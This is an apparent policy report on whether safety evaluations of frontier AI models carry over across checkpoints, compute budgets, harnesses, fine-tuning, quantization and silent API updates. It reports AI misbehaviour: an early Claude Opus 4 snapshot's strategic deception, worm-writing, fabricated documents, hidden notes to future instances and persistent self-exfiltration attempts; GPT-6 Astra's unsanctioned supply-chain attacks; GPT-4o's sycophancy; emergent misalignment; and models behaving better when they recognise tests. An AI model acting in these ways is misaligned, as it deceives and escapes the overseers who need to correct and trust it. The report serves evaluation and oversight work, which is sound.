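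Observers noticed that o1 seemed to do worse than the older o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own tests. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, the tests that set its risk ratings, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects these replies and objects that a document meant to show whether o1 was dangerous largely reported tests of a weaker model. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released versions, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

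The institutes' joint evaluation adds independent evidence of how formatting faults can affect a score. The version of o1 they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. NIST still warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many tests, and it made no claims about other versions. With these adjustments, o1 completed 50% of AISI's software engineering tasks, against 67% for the best comparison model. It completed 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. On the American institute's own hacking tests, o1 did better than the best comparison model, solving 45% of 40 challenges against 35%.

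OpenAI did not give enough support for either part of its argument. An unchanged base model rules out new pretraining, but post-training continued, and it can add substantial capability. "Incremental" describes the amount of training, and a small amount can have a large effect if it fixes a fault that kept the model from using its existing skills.

METR's results for o1, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggest how large that effect could be. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. At that rate, a model that failed 50 out of 100 tasks would have 35 spurious failures. If later training removed the faults behind them and the model then completed those tasks, its score would rise from 50% to 85% without any new underlying skill. Mowshowitz assumed from the performance that METR had the final o1, but the tool failures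 make this doubtful because they resemble the faults that the two institutes found.

OpenAI's claim could mean that the scores would hardly change, or only that the risk ratings would stay the same. Roon's remarks count against the first reading but leave room for the second. In the simplest case, where a rating depends on one score, it carries over if

s + e + d < T.

Here s is the tested checkpoint's score, e is what better prompts and tools would have added to it, d is what the later training added beyond that, and T is the score at which the rating would rise. Thorough testing helps OpenAI's argument, because if evaluators have already worked around the formatting faults, training that fixes them adds little to their estimate of what the model can do. If many faults remain, neither e nor d is known, so a low s gives little reassurance.

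The most direct test would be to run the same tasks on the near-final checkpoint and the released o1, with the same tools and computing budget, then let evaluators improve the prompts and tools for each. They should concentrate on hacking and long autonomous tasks, where a formatting error can spoil an otherwise good attempt. The test would need a fairly large number of attempts. For a model that scores about 45% on 40 independent tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 8 percentage points. Two checkpoints tested separately would have to differ by roughly 22 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Lowering that threshold to 5 points would take about 760 independent attempts on each checkpoint. Using identical tasks for both reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

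Evaluators could also sort the near-final checkpoint's failures by cause, fix those that came from formatting, and check whether the checkpoint then matched the released model. OpenAI could support the word "incremental" with training records showing how much computing it used after the test, on what kinds of task, and whether any of those tasks resembled the dangerous ones. The argument would fail if the released model crossed a risk threshold that the checkpoint did not, or came close enough that the remaining uncertainty mattered.

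None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong to rate o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for hacking and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought more categories might have deserved a medium rating, but would have been surprised if any deserved a high one. Relying on the same reasoning would be much riskier for a model that had already scored near a threshold.

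### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

The version of o1 that outsiders tested probably looked less capable than the released one. Claude Opus 4 had the opposite problem, because outsiders tested a version that behaved worse than the one Anthropic released.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked, and did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe through such scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally".

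Anthropic accepted much of this. It had made similar observations and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning", but attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and changed its training in several ways to correct the problem.

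The changes seem to have worked in tests Anthropic ran on both early and final versions. In one, a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products through a health advice app. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4. It relied on similar scenarios, run partly with an automated audit tool, to conclude that the final model's behaviour was roughly similar to that of other deployed models.

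Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it deserves some credit for disclosing such a damaging result. Its evidence would have been stronger if Apollo had repeated its tests, because only Anthropic, which made the repair, reported that it had worked. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card as a whole but thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version.

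Some early findings still applied to the final model. If the model believed it had already begun a viable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and reported that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". Anthropic was not worried, because it considered its security adequate and the model rarely began such attempts. An evaluator therefore could not have told from the word "early" which findings no longer applied.

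Anthropic's medical test shows that post-training can reverse a finding about a model's conduct even when the base model stays the same. This counts against any general rule that results carry over between versions that share a base model. A developer that benefits from such a reversal should repeat the outside test that found the problem, at least where the evaluator has advised against deployment.

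### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that directly addresses this gap, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it to extend easily to fields such as hacking. It grades how clearly a developer reports its tests, not the quality of the tests themselves.

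Item 3(i) covers which model versions the developer tested. To meet the minimum, a developer must say whether any tested version was identical to the one it finally deployed, and label it if so. It must also say whether each version had all the deployment safeguards or a reduced set, and which versions it used in each evaluation. If it ran an evaluation only on earlier or alternative versions, it must also estimate how their capability differs from the deployed model's to get full credit. A developer that tested the deployed model can get full credit by meeting the minimum.

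McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which an invented developer tests two versions of a model called "Apex 2.7". The developer gives each version a label and a timestamp, describes one as near-final and without mitigations, and states that the other is identical to the public release. Readers learn much more from this one-sentence description than from "an earlier checkpoint".

The requirement for an estimate is deliberately easy to meet, because no well-established method exists. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark hard enough to separate them, or describe differences in training, such as its length, and suggest how they might affect performance. A brief description in words is also acceptable. OpenAI's statement about o1 gives no figure for the difference, but it would probably earn full credit if the card also made clear which version each test used. This leniency may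 be sensible for a voluntary standard that its designers want companies to adopt, but a regulator deciding whether to accept old results would need the measured comparison.

The item also concerns capability, so a literal answer could leave out the change that mattered most in Claude Opus 4. One version can be as good at biology as another but much more willing to help a poisoner. Testing a helpful-only variant also doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the released model's capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, which suggests that helpful-only training can damage performance. A notice that borrowed item 3(i) should therefore also request estimates of differences in conduct and safeguards, and both variants where possible.

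### Gaps in the published record

Developers write most of these records and choose what to include. Evaluators' own reports help, but developers sometimes influence those too. When METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website was subject to this condition. The sensitive information was useful to METR, which explained in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A public body with a statutory notice could demand such answers without giving the developer a veto over its conclusions.

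Even the reported length of a test can be hard to interpret. Chen found that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, lasted 15 days according to the system card and three weeks according to METR's report. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but the difference is large for anyone checking compliance with a minimum period.

The table also cannot show how common outside testing is. Chen included only tests with a stated or approximate duration, so he left out models whose developers disclosed an evaluation but not its length. Undisclosed tests are missing too. Governments also withhold some results. AISI tested o1's biological capabilities, but the joint summary contains only the American findings in that area. AISI has been more open about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, publishing scores for two checkpoints.

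No description in the table includes a hash or other permanent identifier. AISI and Apollo both tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but Chen's entry doesn't show whether AISI had either of Apollo's two checkpoints. If their findings had conflicted, a reader could not have told whether the evaluators disagreed about one model or had tested different ones.

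## Controlled comparisons: how much results differ between versions of one model

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on the same simulated cyber attack. The simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. That checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

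AISI then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably between iterations of one model, without a new release.

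A fair comparison of two checkpoints changes only the weights. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists what must match before anyone can combine two results in one argument: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Most of these match here. In both rounds, AISI used the same simulation, counted full completions, made ten attempts and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. But AISI did not state in either post whether the agent software, the prompts or the simulated network stayed the same. They probably did, or nearly so, though a developer that disputed a finding of material change would still be entitled to ask.

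It is also unclear which checkpoint outside users had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave on 7 April to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says AISI's newer checkpoint is the same as the partners' version, but AISI has not said so. If Epoch AI is right, AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one the partners were already using. Epoch AI also thinks that using one name for both checkpoints led to a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was really better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since some of the people who saw little difference were looking at results for the early checkpoint.

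### What ten runs can establish

The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first, but luck could easily produce a gap of that size. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how easily. The 20 runs contained 9 successes. If the two checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 runs could have been the successful ones, with equal probability, and the number of ways to choose them is

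C(20, 9) = 167,960.

In 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, the first checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. An equally large gap in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure, giving p ≈ 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons, and the result is not significant at the usual 95% level, which requires p below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the first checkpoint to about 60 in favour of the newer one.

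The Cooling Tower simulation adds some evidence. Epoch AI gives the record of all other models on it as 0 of 10. If that includes the first checkpoint, an exact test combining the results from Cooling Tower and The Last Ones gives p ≈ 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, but The Last Ones alone can't establish that.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, a tester needs about

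n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs on each checkpoint. For a true rise from 30% to 60% this gives 42. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and needs about 49. Smaller differences are much more expensive:

| True success rates | Runs on each checkpoint | Tokens for both checkpoints, at 100 million per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 8.4 billion |
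| 30% and 50% | 93 | 18.6 billion |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 71.2 billion |
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 | 275.4 billion |

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by counting completed steps, which gives more information than recording only success or failure. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise enough. However, testers could not learn much about hacking in general from any number of runs on The Last Ones, because every run uses the same simulated network. They would need to test on more networks to draw a broader conclusion.

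### Consequences for a legal test of material change

If a statute required new testing only when a checkpoint scored significantly higher than its predecessor, developers could often avoid retesting models that had really improved. With ten runs on each checkpoint, the comparison would detect a true rise from 30% to 60% only 12% of the time. The rule would also reward making fewer runs, because smaller samples are less likely to show a significant difference.

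A statute could instead require the developer to show that the new checkpoint's success rate is no more than, say, 10 percentage points higher than the old one's. If both checkpoints really succeed 30% of the time, the developer needs about 260 runs on each for an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level. That would be a lot to ask for a routine update. A sensible rule would probably make retesting depend first on facts that nobody has to estimate, such as whether the developer trained the weights further or removed a classifier. Test results could then determine how much retesting is needed.

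A regulator may also not need to know whether the newer checkpoint is better than the old one. If it wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack on an industrial control system, three genuine completions of Cooling Tower show that it can in that simulation, whatever the p-value of the comparison. Failures are less conclusive. A checkpoint that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten attempts, so "0 of 10" is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

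### The same weights with a different computing budget

Changing the system layer can change a score as much as changing the checkpoint. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of computing budgets. They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, using the same agent software for all six. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. The models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when their context filled up. The researchers, most of them at AISI, added existing results from AISI's cyber tests.

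AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Larger budgets, up to 5 million tokens on the academic tasks, improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. On the medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The effect on hacking was larger. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to roughly 14 hours.

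No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so if AISI had capped its runs at 10 million, both Mythos Preview checkpoints would presumably have scored 0 of 10 and looked identical. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a small budget can hide an improvement even when the comparison is otherwise fair. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across a wide range of matched budgets, and the same applies to checkpoints. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, according to AISI, so an average can conceal both gains and losses.

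### Harnesses and safeguards

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model and manages what it remembers between steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. Both scores date from launch day, so the gap does not reflect progress over time. If a notice secured access to Astra's weights but not to OpenAI's supporting software, AISI could get the lower score and misjudge what customers can do with the model.

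The tested and public versions also differ in their safety classifiers. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the developer's cyber classifiers off, as in the July runs that its *Incident Report* describes, whereas the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. AISI's result therefore applies to a model without the classifier layer.

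AISI's result and a separate finding that the classifiers block most dangerous requests don't automatically show how safe public Astra is, even if both are sound. Reynolds explains that the requests in one study may differ from those in the other. To measure what the classifiers contribute, a tester would have to run the same tasks with them on and off.

Even public Astra has more than one configuration. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two customers can therefore get different answers from the same weights, and the results AISI gets through an account depend on how OpenAI has classified that account.

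Testers can also disagree about whether a new version is safer than the last. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, and ran a simulated comparison on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that a target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI's simulation drew on its own staff's coding work, while AISI put the models in a hacking exercise with classifiers off, where a more capable model has more opportunity to overstep. The effect of a rule that excused "safer" new versions from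 retesting would therefore depend on whose tasks were used to judge safety.

### Further fine-tuning

A small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as advice to do harm, about 20% of the time. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a control model trained on secure code gave any, which suggests that the content of the examples caused the change rather than fine-tuning as such.

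The researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. But the experiment poses a problem for any exemption based on the amount of training. By a developer's standards, 6,000 examples is a tiny addition, and OpenAI's description of its later training on o1 as "incremental" would also fit an addition of this size.

Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer tried to keep out. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the first large training run. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not last through fine-tuning. Anyone applying the original model's test results to a fine-tuned version would need to check that the safeguard still worked.

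### Lower numerical precision

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, always changes the hash, but how much it changes behaviour has to be tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four open coding models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each version attempted the same 115 competition problems three times and could run and revise its programs. This gave 345 pairs of results for each comparison.

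Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the eight comparisons. The largest drop was in the 32-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in 13.9% of attempts (48) at 16 bits and 10.7% (37) with one 4-bit method, a fall of nearly a quarter. This difference was significant on its own (p = 0.027), but not after the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons (p = 0.21). They were right to correct, because eight independent comparisons of identical models would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time. Still, there may be a real loss that the experiment was too small to confirm. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of quantized and full-precision models routinely have this weakness.

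The way the models worked changed more clearly than their scores. At 16 bits, the smallest model succeeded in 17 attempts without running code and 10 after running some. With one 4-bit method, those counts were 0 and 25, so its total fell only from 27 to 25. This may not matter for a coding assistant, but a monitoring system that relies on how a model typically works could fail on the compressed version, and a test that recorded only final scores would not detect the change.

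Other experiments suggest that the size of the loss depends on the model and the method. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models at three levels of precision on four medical benchmarks. The loss was negligible at 8 bits and substantial at 4 bits, though it varied by model. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), two models kept nearly all their accuracy at 8 bits, but OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57.4%. GPT-OSS-20B was compressed with a different method, perhaps tuned only on English text, so the loss may come from the compression rather than the model.

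All of these models are small by frontier standards, and larger ones may respond differently. The results are still evidence against exempting every compressed copy from a notice and against treating each new hash as a new model. For most conversions, a paired comparison on the relevant tests would be enough, provided the developer discloses the method as well as the number of bits.

### Checking forecasts against behaviour after release

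Most of these experiments compare versions on artificial tasks. OpenAI has also tried to predict how a candidate model will behave with ordinary users, and then checked the predictions after launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which it calls Deployment Simulation:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
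2. Delete the current model's last answer.
3. Have the candidate model write a new answer in its place.
4. Count how often the new answers contain each kind of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.
5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance. It also applied the method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which means predicting a rate of 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000 conversations when the true rate was 10. The worst errors were around ten times larger. Where a behaviour had become much more or less common after launch, the method still predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did, and better than assuming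 no change.

OpenAI separated two causes of error by simulating a model it had already released, so any mismatch had to come from the simulation rather than from users changing their habits. The simulation accounted for much of the error, including the largest misses. A similar comparison could be used for a notice. If AISI's tested checkpoint and the release candidate answered the same saved conversations, any difference beyond chance would have to come from the model or its settings.

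Such a comparison would cost much less than a cyber simulation, although rare behaviours still need large samples. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 conversations with the same 80% chance as before takes about 235,000 conversations for each version. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method would therefore miss most of the catastrophic behaviour that AISI looks for, and it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

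Models also seem unable to tell the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and two versions may differ in how often they recognise one.

OpenAI has extended the method to internal use. To forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent for its employees, it replayed 120,000 of their sessions with agents running on GPT-5.4. Another model simulated the tools, so the replays did not touch live systems. In the replays, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer could run this check before its staff start using a checkpoint, which is earlier than most pre-release testing.

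OpenAI chose the behaviours, ran the simulations and graded the results, and outsiders don't have its users' conversations. OpenAI tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. AISI could use WildChat without OpenAI's records, at least to find out which of two versions misbehaves more often. OpenAI found that the public conversations identified the better model more often than chance, which is a useful but fairly low standard for a regulator.

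## Observation of released models: changes after launch and what outsiders can detect

OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT about a year before it published its method for forecasting a model's behaviour after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that by 29 April free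 users had the old version back and paying users were due to get it that day.

In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised system prompt, and the old model again. Some users had also tried the new model in a small trial before launch. A notice that requires testing "before release" would have to specify whether such a trial counts as a release.

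OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI had attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

The automated tests and the user trial had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update". A legal duty to report only changes that the developer considers material would therefore have missed this one, even if OpenAI acted in good faith. A duty to report all further training would have covered it, along with the other major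 updates to GPT-4o. OpenAI counts five since May 2024, each with new post-training. But reporting alone might not have revealed the fault. OpenAI's own launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and a public body that tested for the same dangers could have passed the update too.

OpenAI at least explained what it had changed in GPT-4o, but much less is public about xAI's model, Grok. Reports in late December 2025 said that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. They cite only a Commission press release, so the authorities may have learned more in private. But outsiders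 could not tell whether xAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it, and a regulator would need to test those two remedies differently.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a change either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A developer can't declare a change it hasn't noticed, so a regulator that requires declarations would also want its own way to detect changes.

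### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI used to offer programmers a simple way to notice changes. Each response came with a short code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI's documentation describes as identifying the server configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026 they collected 11,600 codes for each of six OpenAI model names, 69,600 in total. They sent the same prompt with the same randomness settings in batches of 100, roughly two batches a day, from one account and one internet address. Because only the time varied, any difference in the code had to come from OpenAI's side.

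| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The dated names are snapshots and the other two are aliases. The alias gpt-4o evidently pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, as OpenAI's documentation stated, because 121 of that snapshot's 129 fingerprints also appeared under the alias. No fingerprint appeared under two different dated snapshots. The fingerprint therefore seems to carry some information about which snapshot answered, even though it varies a great deal within each one.

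That variation shows that OpenAI's server configurations changed, but it doesn't prove that the weights or the model's behaviour did. A large service runs on many groups of machines with different hardware and software, and a request may go to any of them. One set of weights on 129 server setups could produce 129 fingerprints. OpenAI does not publish exactly what makes the fingerprint change, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted the fingerprints without reporting whether the answers changed with them. They conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to serve as a reference. But their definition of instability requires the configurations to be materially different, and a count of fingerprints cannot show that.

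Some evidence suggests that the snapshots behaved consistently. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (the addresses through which programs call a model) for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. One endpoint was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December 2025, before the fingerprint study began. They did detect a change that year in the GPT-4o that Microsoft served through its Azure cloud. Their alarm was set to ignore small shifts, so they could have missed minor changes at OpenAI.

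A notice that required a new test for each new fingerprint would have meant dozens or hundreds of tests per model name in two months. It would also rely on a field that OpenAI has marked as deprecated and left out of its newer interface.

### What developers let outsiders verify

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model customers actually use. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. They also scored seven companies that host models. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not rescore the developers, so it is unclear how closely two independent raters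 would have agreed. Where every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

All nine developers expose versioned identifiers, and seven publish safety results as numbers. Five document a snapshot that a customer can pin, and two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias refers to. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated. None of the nine lets an outsider trace a live response to the evaluated version. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

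OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers access snapshots by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more specific, stating that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not every score describes the released model.

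The zero for tracing responses partly reflects a strict standard. An outsider can match the Opus 4.7 identifier to its system card, but Abraham and Bucknall wanted proof that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers were the ones evaluated, and no developer offers that publicly. Anthropic might have earned the point under a lower standard. The scores also measure only what outsiders can verify, so a developer with a poor score may keep excellent records in private.

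Developers disclose some of the changes they make under a fixed name. DeepSeek has kept the alias deepseek-chat available since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases behind that name over 19 months. A test report that gave the alias without a date could therefore refer to any of ten systems.

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and call the same version later. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the file it names, which attestation would let them verify. Replicate's practice is nonetheless evidence against any claim that permanent identifiers are impractical for a commercial service.

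A notice that covered only the developer's own service would leave out the versions that hosting companies offer. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently there. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

Contracts can make independent checks harder still. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses against competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count the broad clauses because they could plausibly cover benchmarking, though developers might never use them against safety researchers. A statutory power could remove this doubt for a public body.

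### How behavioural fingerprinting works

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence can go out of date without the auditor knowing, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it. Behavioural fingerprinting makes auditors less dependent on the provider. An outsider sends a fixed set of prompts, keeps the answers, and sends the same prompts again later. Models often answer the same question differently, so a single changed answer proves little, and the tester has to compare the whole spread of answers.

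Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that works as follows:

1. It sends 800 short requests, with several for each prompt, and converts each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers lie close together.
2. It repeats this every few hours.
3. For each prompt, it calculates the distance between the old and new sets of answers, and it adds up the results.
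4. It mixes the old and new answers together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.
5. When the evidence over several rounds passes a threshold, it records a change and starts again from the newest answers.

The distance in the third step is

D = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are two old answers, Y and Y′ are two new ones, and E means the average. If the model has not changed, an old answer is typically as far from a new one as it is from another old one, and D is close to zero.

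Leshin and colleagues tested the system by changing a model on their own server. At the next round, it detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Their examples are small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

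Other methods need far fewer requests. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. Log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token, and the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

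For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. If the two scores differ by δ and the temperature is T, the model chooses the first token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)),

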